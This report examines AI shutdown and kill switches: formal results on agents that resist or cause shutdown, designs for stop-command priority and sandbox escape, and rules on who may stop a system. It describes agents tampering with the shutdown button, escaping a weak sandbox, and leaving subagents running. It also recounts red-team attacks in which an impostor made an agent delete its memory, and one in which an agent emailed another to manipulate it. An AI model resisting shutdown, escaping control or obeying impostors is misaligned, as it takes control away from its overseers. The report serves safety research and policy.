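Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, which this example leaves out for simplicity. Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still 0. Q-learning assigns the trip a value of 1 even if a person then makes the robot stand still, because carrying the box was the best next action. Sarsa assigns it 1 in dry weather and 0 in rain, or 0.5 on average. Q-learning is therefore unaffected by the interruptions in the long run, while Sarsa learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

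This is harder to apply to today's AI models. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model directly towards behaviour that earned more reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes these methods, like Sarsa, as unsafe in this respect, although a simple change sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether every method of this type could be easily fixed.

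Their proof also lets some presses of the button have no effect during learning, because a robot interrupted every time it approached a certain place might never learn what to do there. These failures must become ever rarer. They may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a robot working near people. The proof also assumes that the designer has set the rewards correctly, so it doesn't cover a robot that misbehaves because it earns rewards for the wrong thing.

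A system that ignores future interruptions also won't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is shut down at two o'clock every morning and should put its work in order first. They think this may need a completely different solution. An agent that moves records between databases also needs to put its work in order before a shutdown, which is another reason to give the cleanup to a separate program.

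### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems show why these requirements conflict.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. The theorem has six conditions:

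- The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
- Its preferences are consistent. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Exchanging one outcome for an equally good one makes no difference to it.
- Tampering with the button matters to it only for the results.

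Under these conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and an agent that prefers to shut down will try to get them to press it.

An agent with no preference either way would not interfere with the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack a preference. The theorem keeps the conditions of consistency and the irrelevance of other options, and adds Completeness, which means that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or treats them as exactly equal. Exact equality is easily lost, because a slight improvement to either outcome creates a preference.

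Thornley gives the example of an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might find zero to five facts in a short run and zero to five in a long run, which makes 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it stops, and therefore a reason to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed.

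The Third Theorem shows why the time and effort of tampering may not discourage it. The theorem again assumes Completeness and consistent preferences, and adds that the agent is patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later. A useful fact-finder should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. Thornley shows that such an agent would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. More patient agents would give up more. This is a problem for developers, because an agent without patience is useless for long projects.

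Training an agent to dislike tampering would remove the sixth condition of the First Theorem. Thorstad offers his dog as a reason to think something like this is possible. The dog would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working until somebody tells it to stop.

Thornley doubts that training can guarantee that an agent will accept being switched off. If developers penalise tampering, the agent may learn to avoid only the methods it tried during training. Or it may learn a general aversion to tampering that is too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. Researchers don't yet understand the inside of a model well enough to rule out either failure. Even an agent that complied nine times out of ten would be too unreliable for an emergency stop.

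Thornley himself proposes giving up Completeness. He mentioned the idea briefly in 2024 and developed it in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), where POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one complete run of the fact-finder. The agent would prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between runs of different lengths, however many facts each produced.

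Having no preference between the two runs is different from treating them as exactly equal. Somebody who cannot choose between a career in medicine and one in music will probably still be unable to choose if the hospital offers another £100 a year. Similarly, adding one more fact to the long run would not make the agent prefer it. Because the agent has no preference about when it stops, it has no reason to use resources to prevent or cause a press.

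It is hard to train an agent that reliably has this pattern of preferences and is still useful. In 2024 Thornley examined the theorems' conditions, looking for one that a useful agent could be trained to violate and whose violation would keep the agent shutdownable. None clearly met both requirements. A robot with no preference about how long it runs might also have no reason to recharge its battery, so its designer would have to make it treat shutdowns that people order differently from those they don't want. Thorstad objects more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform worse, and that the evidence of danger may not yet justify the loss of performance.

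### Absolute priority for the stop command

Benavoli and colleagues leave the agent's ordinary goals in place and rank the stop command above all of them. If an agent instead adds up points, no fixed reward for obedience is completely safe. When obeying is worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 outweighs it, and a larger reward only raises that threshold.

They therefore propose lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order, where "azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow. The agent first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction about shutdown, and considers its task only to break ties. The ranking depends on the human's instruction, so stopping comes first if she says "shut down" and running comes first if she says "don't shut down".

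*Absolutist AI* (2023) had already argued for absolute rules, which don't require the exact balance that earlier designers had sought. Those designers had tried to make an agent indifferent to the shutdown button by making a press exactly as valuable to it as no press, which is close to impossible.

The main weakness is that the priority is hard to learn from examples of people's choices, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge. Any number of examples can show only that people ranked the stop command above the tasks in those examples. The model might instead learn a very large but finite reward for obedience, which would fit the same examples.

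Deciding how far the priority extends is also hard. If it covers every action that could affect a future stop command, even a tiny improvement in the chance of receiving one would outrank any amount of useful work, and the agent might do nothing except check its connection. If it covers only commands that have already arrived, it no longer discourages the agent from blocking later ones. In either version, a perfectly obedient agent would also obey a stop command from an impostor.

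### Shutdown as the main goal

Conitzer turns the coffee example around by making shutdown the system's primary goal and useful work its second choice. He compares the result to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. It works like this:

1. The developer runs the AI system inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The system can communicate with people only through a narrow channel, such as text.
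2. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developer can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability is enough to get out of it.
3. Between the two is a simple, reliable off button.
4. A system that cannot get out of the inner sandbox falls back on its second choice and helps its users. A system that can get out presses the button.

For example, the developer could set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox when the system visits it. If the system gained unrestricted internet access, it could then shut itself down immediately. It might also do so if it became good enough at manipulating people to persuade someone to visit the site.

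The main weakness is that developers have to foresee every dangerous ability and provide an easy way out for each. Conitzer's proof sketch needs three more assumptions, all strong. Developers must test a system that is just capable enough to escape before they build a dangerous one. That system must press the button at once. The developers must then stop building stronger systems, although they would be tempted to reinforce the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer also warns that people could come to depend on a system that one day finds its way out and shuts down.

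The valve responds to unexpected ability, which is only one kind of danger. An agent with no unusual ability could pay fraudulent invoices using the bank access its owner gave it. It would stay in the inner sandbox and keep paying, so somebody would still need a way to stop it.

### What to rely on inside the system and what to secure outside it

Perez credits engineers with real progress on resistance to shutdown but finds no robust solution in their work. The better ideas can still make resistance less likely. Developers can train a model to comply with stop requests and ensure that interruptions never lower its reward. Deployers can have an agent ask before it takes an uncertain or irreversible action, and send the question to someone who can answer it. Thorstad also recommends making shutdown requests clear and explaining the reason for them, which takes almost no effort.

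None of these measures should count towards the reliability of the emergency stop. Engineers can estimate how many times per million hours a relay will fail dangerously, but nobody has a comparable figure for a model's compliance. A model that behaves well in tests may not do so in situations the tests left out.

An agent that obeys a shutdown command may also fail to stop completely. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt distinguish an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any subagents (other agents working for it) have shut down. A fully cooperative agent might halt but leave a subagent running because it has no record of starting it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) suggests counting a shutdown as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, but notes that this may be hard to measure.

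Every control that can stop the agent, including those that revoke its credentials, should be on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. Another program should record what the agent does and what it starts, so that operators don't have to rely on the agent's own report. The deployer should also restrict the agent's ability to create accounts, copy itself or launch other agents. Testers can test this arrangement by replacing the model with a program that outputs the most obstructive requests they can devise, then trying to stop that program.

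The more harm an agent could do before an outside stop takes effect, the more performance is worth giving up for a more compliant model. For a help-desk chatbot that can only send text, closing the program is usually enough. An agent with administrator access to a hospital's computers could do serious damage in the minutes before anyone reacts, so a more compliant model is worth some loss of speed. The hospital should still withhold any access the agent doesn't need.

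## Deciding who may press it

An outside stop works only if somebody has the authority to use it and does so in time. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want AI kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate them. Governments can order some stops, but private people and companies are usually closer to the system and can act sooner.

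### What each holder can see and lose

In the table, a user is the person the system serves, such as a patient waiting for a delivery. An operator is someone trained to run the system day to day.

| Holder | What they can see | How fast they can act | What they lose by stopping | How they could misuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Visible danger, such as a trapped foot | Seconds, if they notice the button | Almost nothing | Pranks |
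| User | Whether their own order or payment is wrong | Seconds to minutes | The service they wanted | Interrupting other people's service |
| Operator | Alarms, recent activity, the state of the machine | Seconds to minutes, while on duty | Output, and perhaps a manager's goodwill | Halting work in a dispute with the employer |
| Owner or deployer | Complaints, and what else depends on the system | Minutes to hours | Revenue | Putting pressure on customers or staff |
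| Manufacturer or developer | Faults that recur across many customers | Minutes, once it has decided | Sales and customers' trust | Disabling products in a dispute over payment |
| Cloud provider | Computing load and network traffic, but rarely their purpose | Minutes | One customer's fees | Cutting off a competitor |

People may stop a machine too readily if they lose nothing by stopping it, or wait too long if they would lose a lot. An operator has a good view of the danger, but if her manager blames her for every needless stop, she will wait for more evidence. Her employer can help by promising in writing not to punish stops made in good faith, even unnecessary ones.

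A developer can notice patterns that no single customer can. If agents at forty companies start paying the same fake supplier, each company sees only one odd invoice. But the developer may have no plan for acting on the pattern. Perez examined leading developers' safety frameworks and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

Developers can also stop a service for reasons unrelated to danger. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a customer's access if the law prohibits the service or if providing it becomes materially more expensive. The terms exclude liability for the customer's losses. In Mondaq's example, an accountancy practice that uses an agent to take on new clients might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks could be disastrous. Mondaq recommends having a plan for switching to another supplier,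 older technology or manual work.

A cloud provider may see that a program is sending unusual traffic but not know that the same account runs a hospital's appointment system. It should normally contact the customer first and suspend the account only if nobody responds or the harm is spreading to others.

### One person, two people or any of several

Giving more people the power to stop a system makes a missed stop less likely and a wrongful one more likely. Requiring several people to agree has the opposite effect.

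Suppose that in a real emergency each employee has an 80% chance of noticing the danger and ordering a stop in time. When something odd but harmless happens, each has a 1% chance of ordering a needless stop. If they judge independently, the common rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Real emergencies missed | Harmless events that cause a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% |
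| Both of two | 1 − 0.8² = 36% | 0.01² = 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 10.4% | 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03% |

Requiring two people to both press the switch almost eliminates needless stops but misses more than a third of emergencies. Requiring any two of three people results in fewer needless stops and fewer missed emergencies than relying on one named person, provided the second person is awake and reachable. The calculation leaves out the time spent finding that person.

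Whether to let any one of three people stop the system or require two to agree depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If there are 100 harmless oddities for every real emergency, letting one person act prevents about 0.096 missed stops per emergency and causes about 2.94 more needless ones. Letting one person act is therefore worthwhile if a missed stop does more than about 31 times as much harm as a needless one (2.94 ÷ 0.096). A robot that could crush somebody meets this test easily, because a needless stop delays a delivery by a few minutes. Withdrawing an AI model from every customer might not, because a needless withdrawal could interrupt thousands of businesses.

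The weakest assumption is that holders miss emergencies independently of one another. If the monitoring screen shows nothing wrong in one emergency out of ten, everybody who relies on it misses that emergency, and the chance that they all miss one rises from 0.8% to at least 10%. More than a dozen people passed the trapped man at Davis station, so adding holders likely to make the same mistake may achieve little. A company gains more by choosing people who see different things, such as an engineer who watches the logs and a clerk who answers suppliers' complaints.

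The rule can also differ by action. Any one person could pause the system immediately, and two could then decide whether to shut it down or restart it. Missed stops would be as rare as under the "any one of three" rule, and a needless stop would last only until the two had reviewed it.

### California's refinery rule

California divides the authority differently in its oil refineries, where shutting down abruptly or in the wrong order can be dangerous. After a chemical release and fire at the Chevron refinery in Richmond on 6 August 2012, a working group convened for the governor recommended safety improvements, according to CalChamber Alert's *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation* (2017). The resulting regulation took effect on 1 October 2017.

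The text, in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, requires employers to set up procedures that guarantee three powers:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut down all or part of it because of a safety hazard.
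- The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

A qualified operator is someone the employer has designated after training and a demonstration of competence. A worker who smells gas can warn the operator without knowing which valve to close first, because the operator knows and has the authority to act. In the calculation above, the recommendations raise the operator's chance of noticing an emergency without increasing the number of people who can order a needless shutdown.

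The arrangement still depends on one person's judgement. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, operators saw alarms but misread the cause. A refinery could reduce this risk by letting a second qualified operator order the shutdown if the first declines.

Employers must record every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown. They must also let employees report hazards anonymously and must answer written reports within 30 days. The regulation requires employers to record their responses to these reports, but for a shutdown recommendation they have to record only the recommendation itself. A company that borrows the rule for its AI systems should also record the operator's answer and the reason for it, so that an investigator can see why nobody stopped an agent that a clerk had warned about.

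The regulation also addresses the fear of blame by requiring employers to assess, at least every five years, whether their incentive schemes discourage people from reporting hazards and whether safety takes priority during an emergency. A California Legislature analysis of a later bill, SB 966, lists the three powers almost word for word among the bill's requirements, with a deadline of 1 April 2027.

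### Checking who sent the command

A stop button on a robot needs no password. Anyone who can reach it is close enough to see the danger, and logging in would take time that a trapped person may not have. But a stop command sent over a network could come from anyone, anywhere.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents that had email accounts, memory files, and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash checked the account's permanent ID, which had not changed, and refused.

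The impostor then opened a new private channel with Ash. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange, accepted the display name as proof of ownership, and began to prepare a system shutdown. On the impostor's orders, it also deleted the files that held its memory and settings and accepted a change in who had administrative access. The impostor and the owner were colleagues testing their own laboratory's agents, so the test shows that the attack works but doesn't measure how often criminals use it.

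Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, but this protects only against impostors on Discord. They consider any agent vulnerable if it relies on the identity somebody presents without cryptographic proof or several independent checks.

People can also get an agent to stop without impersonating anyone. Another researcher, who was not the owner, repeatedly reproached Ash for a real mistake until it agreed to leave its own server. Chris reversed this with one message. In a third test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a rule document that the researcher could edit later, then added an "Agents' Security Test Day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it do so. A request from one agent to stop another should therefore go to a person as a warning, and the receiving agent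 should not treat it as an order.

A company can take the decision about who is giving the order away from the model:

1. The operator logs in to a control program on a separate machine, using a physical security key.
2. The control program writes a command that names the agent and says whether to pause it or shut it down. It adds a number that it has never used before and signs the command with a secret cryptographic key.
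3. A program outside the agent checks the signature, looks up whether this operator may order this act, and rejects any number it has already seen. An attacker therefore cannot record an old command and send it again.
4. That program stops the agent without consulting the model, and records who gave the order.

These checks can also lock out an authorized person, for example if she has lost her security key or the login system has failed. The company therefore needs a way to stop the system without that login, such as having a technician disconnect the server. Restarting doesn't need a backup method because it can wait until the login works again.

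### The switch as a target

An attacker could use a kill switch to cause an outage, or disable it and then create a danger that it would normally have stopped.

In 2017 attackers used the Triton malware against the automatic shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that in August they tried to use the malware to reprogram the safety controllers. When a check on the controllers' code failed, the system started a safe shutdown, and the investigation that followed found the malware.

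According to a press account reposted by InfoSec News, the malware had already triggered a shutdown in June, but the plant's staff blamed a mechanical fault. The owners called in investigators only after the August shutdown. The attackers had reached the safety controllers and caused two shutdowns, but no chemical release. The catastrophe described in the press account might have happened if they had disabled the protection and then made other equipment malfunction.

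The code check worked because the system was fail-safe. A program that guards an AI agent could check its own code in the same way and cut off the agent's access if it found an unauthorised change. Staff should treat an unexplained stop as a possible attack until they know the cause.

Adding holders also gives thieves more accounts to steal. If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 3% with three accounts and about 39% with fifty (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A company that gives every employee a switch should therefore limit it to a pause that is easy to reverse.

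### Switches held by a distant manufacturer

A manufacturer that discovers a fire risk in its batteries could use a remote stop to halt every affected vehicle within minutes. The owner then depends on the manufacturer's good faith, its security, and how it responds to pressure from its own government.

#### Buses in Oslo

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. It tested them in a disused mine, which kept the buses away from mobile networks.

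Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access the battery and power controls on its bus through a Romanian SIM card. The access was for software updates and fault diagnosis, but "in theory" Yutong could also use it to stop the bus or make it inoperable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over a mobile network.

Ruter's published findings describe access that might allow Yutong to stop a bus, but mention no instance of Yutong doing so. Ruter, which had just over 100 Yutong buses, said that nobody could operate its buses remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Some newspapers went further. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) quotes a German outlet's claim that the test had shown that 850 Yutong buses in Norway "could be remotely controlled".

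Yutong denies that a remote stop is even possible. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. These rules don't show what a dishonest employee or an intruder could do with the connection. Ruter examined the bus itself, so its finding carries more weight on that point. Experts also found weaknesses, since fixed by the provider, in a Chinese update platform whose clients include Yutong. People the manufacturer never intended to have this control may therefore be able to stop a bus remotely.

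Ruter could remove the SIM card, but the bus would also lose other connected services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Instead, Ruter is adding firewalls and a delay that lets its staff inspect incoming signals before they reach the bus. This is a good compromise for updates, but the delay would also slow an urgent stop from the manufacturer. Ruter also plans stricter security requirements for future purchases. It expects later buses to be harder to isolate because their systems will be more closely connected.

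#### Nvidia's chips

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes any kill switch in its products. It published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, after Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips. Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers". Its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as data centres, so an attacker who took over the switch could do widespread harm.

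Nvidia prefers optional software that the customer controls to a kill switch in the chip. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the encrypted messages. Researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with it. Nvidia also compares a chip switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

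Supporters of chip controls reply that the main bill didn't require what Nvidia was attacking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI chips and report suspected smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a mechanism "such as a kill switch". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a location check based on signal delays needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away.

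Nvidia's worry about what might follow has some basis. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which criticises the bill, points to a 2024 proposal from RAND, a research organisation, for chips that do only a limited amount of work before their licence needs renewal. In Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. This would give the licence issuer a switch much like the one Petrie designed.

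The case for such a switch is strongest when a smuggler has the chip, because software that the customer controls is no help and a location check can reveal where the chip is but cannot turn it off. The strongest objection is that a hospital that bought its chips legally could have its scanners fail because of somebody else's mistake. The smuggler's and the hospital's chips would probably have the same switch, since a chip leaves the factory before anyone knows who will end up with it. Petrie's proposal to make several independent parties sign each licence reduces the risk from a single thief or hostile official, but it doesn't let any of those parties see what the chip is doing.

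So far, the practical changes concern tracking. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its location-checking tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

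### A hospital delivery robot

In the two allocations below, shutting a system down means taking it out of service until somebody finds the cause of the problem. The example robot carries meals, linen and medicines along corridors it shares with patients.

| Who | Pause | Shut down | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone nearby | This robot, with the red button | No | No |
| Nurse in charge of the ward | All robots on the ward | No | After a needless press, once she has checked the robot and the floor around it |
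| Control-room operator | Any robot or the whole fleet | Any robot or the whole fleet | After a routine pause, once somebody on the spot confirms that the way is clear |
| Hospital safety engineer | Any robot or the whole fleet | Any robot or the whole fleet | After an injury or unexplained fault, together with the control-room operator |
| Manufacturer | No, but it can ask the hospital to | No | No |

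Patients and visitors can press the button because they may be the only people who see a trapped foot. Some will press it needlessly. If that happens 20 times a week and each press takes a nurse three minutes, the hospital loses an hour of staff time a week, which is acceptable. Pressing the button should also alert the control room and show a message on the robot that help is coming. Staff need a way to release the brakes and push the robot aside, because it might have stopped in front of a fire door or an approaching emergency bed.

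The manufacturer has no remote stop because it can't see whether a robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre. If the manufacturer discovers a dangerous fault, it can phone the control room, which must be staffed whenever the robots are running. The hospital should write this arrangement into the purchase contract and check that the manufacturer's update connection can't stop the motors.

### A company's software agent

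The agent here pays invoices and emails suppliers.

| Who | Pause | Shut down | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | The agent's payments, using a normal company login | No | No |
| Supplier | No, but it can call a staffed phone line | No | No |
| Finance manager on duty | All of the agent's work | No | After a false alarm |
| Security officer on duty | All of the agent's work | Yes, alone | After a shutdown, together with the finance manager |
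| Developer or cloud provider | Its own service, with immediate notice to the company | Its own service, with immediate notice | Its own service, but not the agent |
| Another software agent | No, but it can send an alert | No | No |

A clerk who notices an odd invoice can hold all payments without convincing a manager. If she is wrong, some suppliers get their money a few hours late. Staff should be able to pay wages and other urgent bills by hand in the meantime. A supplier can't pause the agent, because a fraudster posing as one could then block the company's payments. The employee who answers the phone can pause it after hearing the supplier's complaint.

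The security officer, acting alone, can shut the agent down because an agent that is creating new accounts could do more damage while she looks for a colleague. Shutdown revokes the agent's credentials, so a restart requires new ones. She and the finance manager must both agree to a restart, because the finance manager knows whether the payments were wrong and the security officer knows whether the agent still has access it shouldn't have. If they disagree, the agent stays off and staff pay the invoices themselves.

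## Requiring a switch by law and letting a government order a stop

A hospital that decides who may stop its robots can change the arrangement after a bad week. A legislature writes rules for organisations it doesn't run, and amending them can take years. It also has three separate legal acts to choose from:

1. A law can require that a switch exist. In 1893, as Perez notes, the US Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer driving a train could control its speed.
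2. A law can forbid anyone to disable the switch. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 forbids every person, visitors included, to interfere intentionally or recklessly with anything that the law requires for safety.
3. A law can let an authority order a stop, as US aviation officials did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

Inspectors can check that a system has a switch long before an emergency, but they usually need a test or a log to find out whether someone has disabled it. To order a stop, a government needs evidence of danger, often within hours, and someone able to carry out the order. If the law only requires a switch, the company remains free to bypass it or decide not to use it. Giving a minister the power to order a stop, without also requiring a switch, may fail because nobody has built the means to obey.

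### The law in force

The European Union's AI Act deals with stopping AI systems in three main places. The first two concern high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending and policing, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products.

| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires or allows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Developers of high-risk systems | The people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
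| 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | They must suspend use if they have reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow its instructions | The same dates |
| 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | It may request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it | 2 August 2026 |

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 set the later dates, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission can therefore already ask for a model's withdrawal, but the Act doesn't yet require a bank's credit-scoring system to have a stop.

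Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", as Perez quotes it, but leaves "safe state" undefined. Article 26(5) is more unusual because it requires the deployer to use the stop. The deployer must also tell the developer and the authorities. Under Article 93 the Commission makes a "request", but under Article 101 it can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

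The Act has no general offence of disabling a stop. The closest provision is Article 25, which gives the developer's duties to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system. An agent that pays a company's invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk list, so the Act would not require it to have a stop even after 2027. Separate rules for machinery apply from January 2027.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to stop generating illegal content when they find it, and to restrict or end service to users who break the law. The Chinese duty suits chatbots better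 than agents, because a provider can delete illegal text much more easily than it can reverse a payment an agent has made.

Only seven of the forty AI instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how several organisations should coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. Perez found no federal regime for stopping AI in the United States, where state AI laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. When US officials wanted to stop a model in June 2026, they had to use a power designed for another purpose.

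### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and which the company had given only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, programs called classifiers screened each request and sent those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

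On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, citing national security. The directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

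Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Anthropic restored access on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back in service worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

The repair suggests that the weakness was real, but it doesn't show that cutting off every foreign user was justified. An order to fix the classifier within a few days might have had the same result. Outsiders can't judge whether such an order would have been too slow, because the government kept its evidence secret. If other public models did have comparable abilities, the withdrawal also removed little of the danger.

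About a week before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which recognises the risks of the most capable models and of agents. It doesn't state who may halt a model in use, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. It therefore gave the directive no legal support.

That month, the government also asked OpenAI to postpone the release of GPT-5.6, without issuing an order, and OpenAI complied under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements with AI companies. A request is quicker than an order and avoids a dispute over legal powers, but it leaves the company with no decision to appeal and the public with no official reasons.

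Lieu uses the June episode to answer people who think the government already has the tools it needs. He writes that officials had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" that had no defined risk thresholds and no steps between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced their alternative on 23 July. The terms below come from a 13 July draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

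| Point | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year; personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt |
| Required abilities | To stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down |
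| Trigger for an order | A "covered incident": sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or a loss of control |
| Who orders | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
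| Duties after an order | To preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where possible, and confirm compliance, which the government then checks |
| Review | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with a decision due in five days; a petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Maximum fines | $2 million a day for breaking the Act's other rules, $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions |

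Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, so the company would carry out any order itself. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials could tell a company to slow a model or disable one capability. The Secretary would also have to consider whether to require companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

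The revenue test could leave out new models. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the bill means that particular model, Anthropic would have had no duties for it until 2027 at the earliest. This problem would not arise if the phrase means all of a company's large models together. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the test would cover a research model that the developer has never offered to customers.

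The cost test also weakens over time. At $4 for an hour's use of an AI chip, $100 million buys 25 million hours. If the price falls to $2, a developer can use 50 million hours before the Act applies. Homeland Security could correct both tests, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year. The same power would let officials extend the Act to many more companies without a vote in Congress.

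#### Would it have covered the events of 2026?

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". In June the government knew of a demonstrated way around Fable 5's safeguards, but no deaths, damage, sabotage or loss of control had been reported. On those facts, the bill would not have authorised the June directive, even though Lieu cites that episode as a reason to pass it. The bill mentions acting on a "credible risk" of an incident only where it describes the abilities that companies might have to maintain.

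The draft bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. It is dated three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so it probably wasn't written with that incident in mind. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied because its agents were being tested. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet.

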